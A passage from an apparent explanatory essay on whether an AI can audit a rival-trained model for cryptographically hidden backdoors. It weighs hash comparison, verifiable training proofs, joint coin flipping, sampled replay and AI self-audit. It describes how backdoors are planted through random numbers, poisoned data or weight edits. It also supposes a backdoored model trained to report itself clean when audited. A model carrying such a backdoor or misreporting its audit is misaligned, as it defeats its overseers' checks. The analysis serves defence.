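- the rival controlled a channel through which a trainer can provably plant a hidden backdoor;
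- the model is of a kind that the proof covers;
- the auditor is efficient and the hardness assumption is true;
- the auditor has no clean copy of the model;
- the auditor examines only the finished model.

The white-box proofs mostly don't cover today's AI systems. No one has proved whether an AI that reads the weights of an ordinary language model would find a working backdoor in it.

A language model receives text and cannot read its own weights unless someone gives it the files and the software to open them. Without these it is a black-box auditor, and black-box auditors cannot detect the signature backdoor in any kind of model. An AI that has the files must also trust that they belong to the model that is running.

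The argument also applies to language models if the bank wants a certificate that the rival never tampered with the model, which is a stronger claim than that the model contains no working backdoor. Suppose the rival supplied random starting weights with a hidden pattern, and the bank's developers then trained the model honestly. If the lattice assumption is true, no efficient auditor can detect the pattern's influence in the finished weights, whatever the type of network. So an AI cannot certify by inspection that starting weights supplied by a rival were honestly chosen. Nobody knows whether the pattern would still give the rival any control after training.

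### What the rival had access to

A rival that trained the model could have inserted a backdoor by any method, including adding a signature check, tampering with the random numbers or editing the finished weights. There is no clean copy to compare against, because the rival made the only copy. If the model is of a kind the proofs cover, all five premises can be true together. For an ordinary language model, the AI can list what it looked for and did not find, but such a list provides much less assurance than a certificate.

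The bank is hardly better off if the rival trained only the base model and the bank's own developers fine-tuned it. The developers can account for every change they made, but not for what was already in the model. Fine-tuning may leave a backdoor working, and developers who don't know the trigger cannot check whether it did.

A rival that supplied only the random numbers, perhaps by maintaining the software that generates them, would not need to see the data or the model. This case fits the proofs most closely, and replaying the training run would reveal nothing wrong. Of the two white-box backdoors that a rival could plant this way in a useful network, only the collision backdoor lets it do something that outsiders provably cannot.

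If the rival contributed only poisoned training data, the first premise fails, at least for trigger rules that reach the model through labels, because under Kaneko's theorem those rules cannot have cryptographic protection. But even without a proof that the rival can hide a backdoor, the AI may lack a reliable way to find one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter language model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. ProjectDiscovery's researchers believe that almost none of the tools companies now run would detect such a backdoor.

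If the bank's developers recorded who supplied each training example, they can also remove the rival's examples and train again. This takes a full training run, but nobody has to recognise which examples are poisoned.

### Comparison with a clean copy

The bank is in the best position if its developers trained the model themselves and the rival only had access to the file afterwards. If they kept a copy out of the rival's reach, they can compare the two files bit by bit. This exposes any edit, however well the rival disguised it, because the developers don't have to recognise a backdoor to see that the files differ.

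Developers can keep a cryptographic hash of the model file, typically 256 bits long, instead of the whole file, because nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. When training ends, they compute the hash, sign it and publish it. Anyone who later receives the model can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing one digit of one weight among billions produces a completely different hash.

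In November 2026 Microsoft researchers reached the same conclusion from experiments with edited models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, they found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits when asked to look for them, but that reliable detection requires the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. Microsoft advises companies to compare every version of a model with its declared base before using it and again after each update.

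Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA had given similar advice a month earlier. According to Help Net Security's summary of their joint guidance, companies should check a model file's signature before testing the model, because testing cannot establish what a file is, "only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, companies should record its integrity as an open risk.

The comparison is reliable only if the copy was made before the rival had access to the model and reached the bank by a route the rival did not control. If the rival trained the original, a perfect match shows only that nobody has altered the rival's work since the copy was made.

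Legitimate changes also complicate the comparison. Fine-tuning alters many weights, and compressing a model to save memory can alter nearly all of them. Microsoft suggests looking at the pattern of changes, because fine-tuning usually spreads them widely while a planted backdoor tends to involve large changes to a few groups of weights. A rival that knows this can try to spread its changes too. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told ITPro that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. He also noted that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for AI agents as auditors.

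A safer method is to repeat the legitimate change on the clean copy and compare the results. Compression usually produces the same output from the same input, so the two files should match exactly. Developers can repeat fine-tuning if they recorded the data, its order and the random numbers, although rounding on different hardware may leave small differences.

The bank can run the comparison with an ordinary hashing program on a separate computer. It should not rely on the AI for the result, because the rival may have edited the model.

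### Certifying the training instead of the model

When no clean copy exists, the bank can ask for evidence of how the trainer made the model. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues discussed this approach under the name "verifiable delegation of learning". The bank and the trainer agree on a training program and a dataset. The trainer runs the program and produces a cryptographic proof that the result is correct, which the bank can check with far less computation than the training took. A trainer who ran a different program would have only a small chance of getting the bank to accept a false proof.

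The proof shows that the model equals Train(*D*, *r*), where *D* is the data and *r* is the random numbers, but not that *r* came from a fair source. A trainer can therefore plant the cosine backdoor through *r* and still truthfully prove every step.

Other certified computations have a similar limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools that certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. Such tools can also certify that the program fetched a weather report from a given website, but not that the report was accurate.

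Goldwasser and colleagues name three ways to certify the random numbers as well. The auditor can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties can generate them jointly.

If the auditor supplies the random numbers for training, the trainer only has to prove that it used them. But whoever chooses the numbers can hide a pattern in them, so a bank acting as auditor could plant a backdoor in a model that Snoogle also intends to use. Rivals that distrust each other would therefore refuse each other's numbers.

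Goldwasser and colleagues do not prescribe a method for the trainer's proof. The trainer could derive all the numbers from a short public seed, using a standard program that neither party designed. The trainer could then choose the seed but not the individual numbers. Suppose a cosine network has 1,200 features, and a key is usable if its product with every row of weights is within 0.002 of a half-integer. If the program's output behaves like true randomness, a given key fits all 1,200 rows with probability 0.004¹²⁰⁰, less than 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰. Even a rival who tried a trillion seeds, and many possible keys for each, would have practically no chance of finding a match.

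The trainer could still try many seeds and keep one that suits it. If one honest model in a million would approve a certain fraudulent application, training a million models would give the trainer a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one that does.

Joint coin flipping takes the choice of seed away from both sides. Manuel Blum described a version for two parties in 1981. Suppose the bank and Snoogle want a random number from 0 to 999:

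1. Snoogle secretly picks 613 and a long random string, and sends the bank a hash of the two together.
2. The bank picks 742 and announces it.
3. Snoogle reveals 613 and the string, and the bank checks that they give the same hash.
4. Both add the numbers to get 1,355 and keep the last three digits, 355.

Snoogle cannot change its number after hearing 742, because it can't feasibly find another number and string with the same hash. The bank doesn't know Snoogle's number when it chooses its own, so it can't steer the result. Without the long string, the bank could hash all thousand possible numbers and see which one matched. If either side picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

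The same procedure with 256-bit numbers produces a seed for the whole training run. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using several servers. If all of them send their hashes before any reveals its number, one honest server is enough. The bank should also decide in advance to treat a refusal to reveal as a failed certification. Snoogle learns the result first, and if it dislikes 355, it can claim that its computer has crashed. If the bank agrees to start again each time, Snoogle can keep going until it gets a number it likes.

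Even with certified random numbers, the proof covers only a program that the bank specified. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this the more serious limitation, because the method then helps only clients who lack computing power. A client who lacks expertise lets the trainer write the program, and the trainer may include a step that attaches a signature check. The proof would then certify that the trainer attached it correctly. An AI that depends on a rival's training expertise would have the same problem.

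### The cost of proving a training run

Proofs of training take a lot of computation because they must cover every calculation in every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with four from 2023 and 2024, called zkPoT, Confidential-DPproof, ZKAudit and Kaizen. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for fine-tuning.

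| System | Model | Weights | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | Training | 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | Training with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | One training step | 5½ minutes |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
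| Akgül and colleagues | Language models | Small added matrices only | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One evaluation, no training | 41 to 59 seconds |

Proofs that cover the training of all of a network's weights have been produced only for networks of up to about ten million weights. At Kaizen's speed, proving a 10,000-step run on one machine would take 102 days. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2025 system that takes less than a second per step for a network of about the same size.

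If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with seven billion weights would take about a week per step at Kaizen's speed. At one second per ten million weights, each step would take about 12 minutes, and 100,000 steps would take a little over two years. Splitting the work among several machines could reduce these times, but the much larger batches of data on which developers train language models would increase them. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a check that needs less computation, describes proof systems as still computationally demanding and difficult to deploy for large models.

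The figures for language models in the table are lower because the proofs cover less. The method of Akgül and colleagues applies to fine-tuning that leaves the base model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. Proving 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning would take two to four days, and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. But the proof starts from a public base model and does not cover that model's training. If the rival trained the base model, it may contain a backdoor even if the proof certifies that the fine-tuning was honest.

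In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. The trainer therefore cannot swap in a different model or tailor it to the test. The system does not prove how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues give a time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but they calculated this by adding up the times for individual operations, some of them estimated, instead of proving a complete evaluation. A backdoored model passes this kind of test because it performs normally on ordinary texts, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

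### Checking a sample of the steps

Auditors can get evidence with less computation by repeating only part of the training run. In Liu and Sharma's system, the trainer keeps a signed record of every step, with a fingerprint of the weights before and after it. The system then repeats randomly chosen steps and checks that the results match the record. Liu and Sharma tried it on language models with up to 2.02 billion weights, about 200 times as many as the models used in cryptographic proofs of full training. It increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent.

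The trainer's own computer produces the record. To stop the trainer from forging it, the fast version relies on an obfuscated program that the trainer supposedly cannot copy or alter. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. They describe a cryptographic alternative that would be slower.

Random checks are better at catching a largely invented training run than a single malicious change. An auditor who repeats one step in a hundred will miss a run with 300 false steps about 5 per cent of the time, but will miss a run with one false step 99 per cent of the time. A rival may need only one false step to replace the weights with edited ones.

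*SciCheck* (2026), another system based on repeating parts of the run, acknowledges the problem. In its experiments, the auditor would have had only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of catching a trainer who tampered with one segment, for instance to plant a backdoor. The basic protocol also lets a trainer present segments from one run and deliver a model from another. To prevent this, the auditor must check that each segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the delivered model.

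None of this certifies the starting weights. The auditor in Liu and Sharma's system has them, but if the rival supplied them, a pattern hidden there would not make any later step false. A natural remedy would be to derive the starting weights and all later random choices from a seed generated by joint coin flips, and to include the seed in the record. The checks would then also cover the random numbers, though they could still miss a single false step.

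### Whether a more intelligent auditor would do better

The proofs cover every efficient algorithm, including any a very intelligent AI might run. At 128-bit security, the best known attacks need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a million machines, each performing 10¹⁸ steps a second, about ten million years. If an AI made the attack a thousand times faster, it would still take about ten thousand years.

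A competent Python programmer can plant the cosine backdoor. The rival's advantage over the auditor comes from knowing the key, so an AI auditor far more capable than the rival may still be unable to find the backdoor.

Intelligence helps where the proofs do not apply. A rival may choose a key that is too short, as in the 2026 tests that hid keys of only ten coordinates, or edit an ordinary language model clumsily. A capable auditor could find weaknesses that no existing detector tests for. It could also use evidence from outside the model, such as access logs, or find inconsistencies in the rival's account of the training.

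The bank can test an AI that claims to detect cryptographic backdoors by training a hundred random-feature networks, planting keys in half of them at random, and asking the AI to identify which ones have keys. If the AI gets about half right, it is doing no better than chance, and its certificates for such networks provide no evidence. If it gets nearly all of them right, either the bank chose keys that were too short or the AI has found a serious attack on the underlying problem.

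The same definition also covers an AI that audits itself. A procedure that runs a model on its own files and records whether it reports itself clean is efficient if the model is, so it counts as one of the auditors in the definition. A model with a white-box undetectable backdoor therefore reports itself clean almost exactly as often as an honestly trained one. By the same reasoning, if an AI is trained from a rival's random starting weights, its report about itself does not depend noticeably on whether those weights contained a hidden pattern.

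When a model audits itself, the rival may have shaped the auditor, which is a further weakness outside the proofs. A rival that trained a language model could have trained it to overlook certain edits or to report that it is clean. If the audit request contained a trigger, the rival could control the result. An independent AI avoids this problem if the rival had no part in making it, but the proofs' limits on efficient auditors still apply to it.

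### AI attacks on the hardness assumptions

An AI could change these conclusions by finding an efficient algorithm for the hard problem itself, and in 2026 AI models contributed to attacks on lattice cryptography. In July Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, which it had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). Anthropic also credits unreleased versions of Claude with its November results on module lattices, in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat (*Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026).

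The November papers came with unusually strong support for their correctness. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the release included versions of the main claims in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

The attack is still far from usable. Researchers who reviewed it told NPR that it would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would take many more atoms than the observable universe contains. The Free Press Journal reports that the cryptographers' group CIRG calls the scale "galactic" but expects improvements soon.

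This progress has not given AIs a way to detect the cosine backdoor, because the attack does not work on the unstructured lattices that protect the backdoor. The AI models' failure to weaken those lattices is some evidence that current AIs cannot detect such backdoors, but it is limited because the models may improve and a company may not publish everything it finds.

If an AI found an efficient algorithm for solving problems on arbitrary lattices, it could probably detect cosine backdoors even in models that trainers had sold years earlier, since the pattern stays in the weights. But it would have to demonstrate this ability before others had reason to trust its certificates, for example by solving lattice problems they chose.

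Even this would not expose the planted collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues, because hiding them does not depend on a lattice assumption. The assumption only keeps outsiders from finding equally good collisions. An outsider with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search, so the key would no longer give the rival any special power. The bank still could not tell whether the rival had planted a key, but a planted key would matter less.

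### Proving that a backdoor exists

The bank's AI cannot find the backdoor, but a rival that has the key can prove the backdoor exists by revealing the key. For a planted collision, a zero-knowledge proof could convince the bank without revealing the key. A rival that is bluffing can do neither, so the bank can reasonably ask for proof before it gives in to a threat.

The bank learns nothing if the rival declines. One valid key proves that there is a backdoor, but the AI would have to rule out every possible key to prove by inspection that there is none. If a key is a list of 10,000 plus or minus signs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

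Even an exhaustive check for planted collisions would not show whether a rival had tampered with the network, because honest networks also contain some working keys. The AI needs to know whether the rival already has one of these keys, and the weights do not contain that information.
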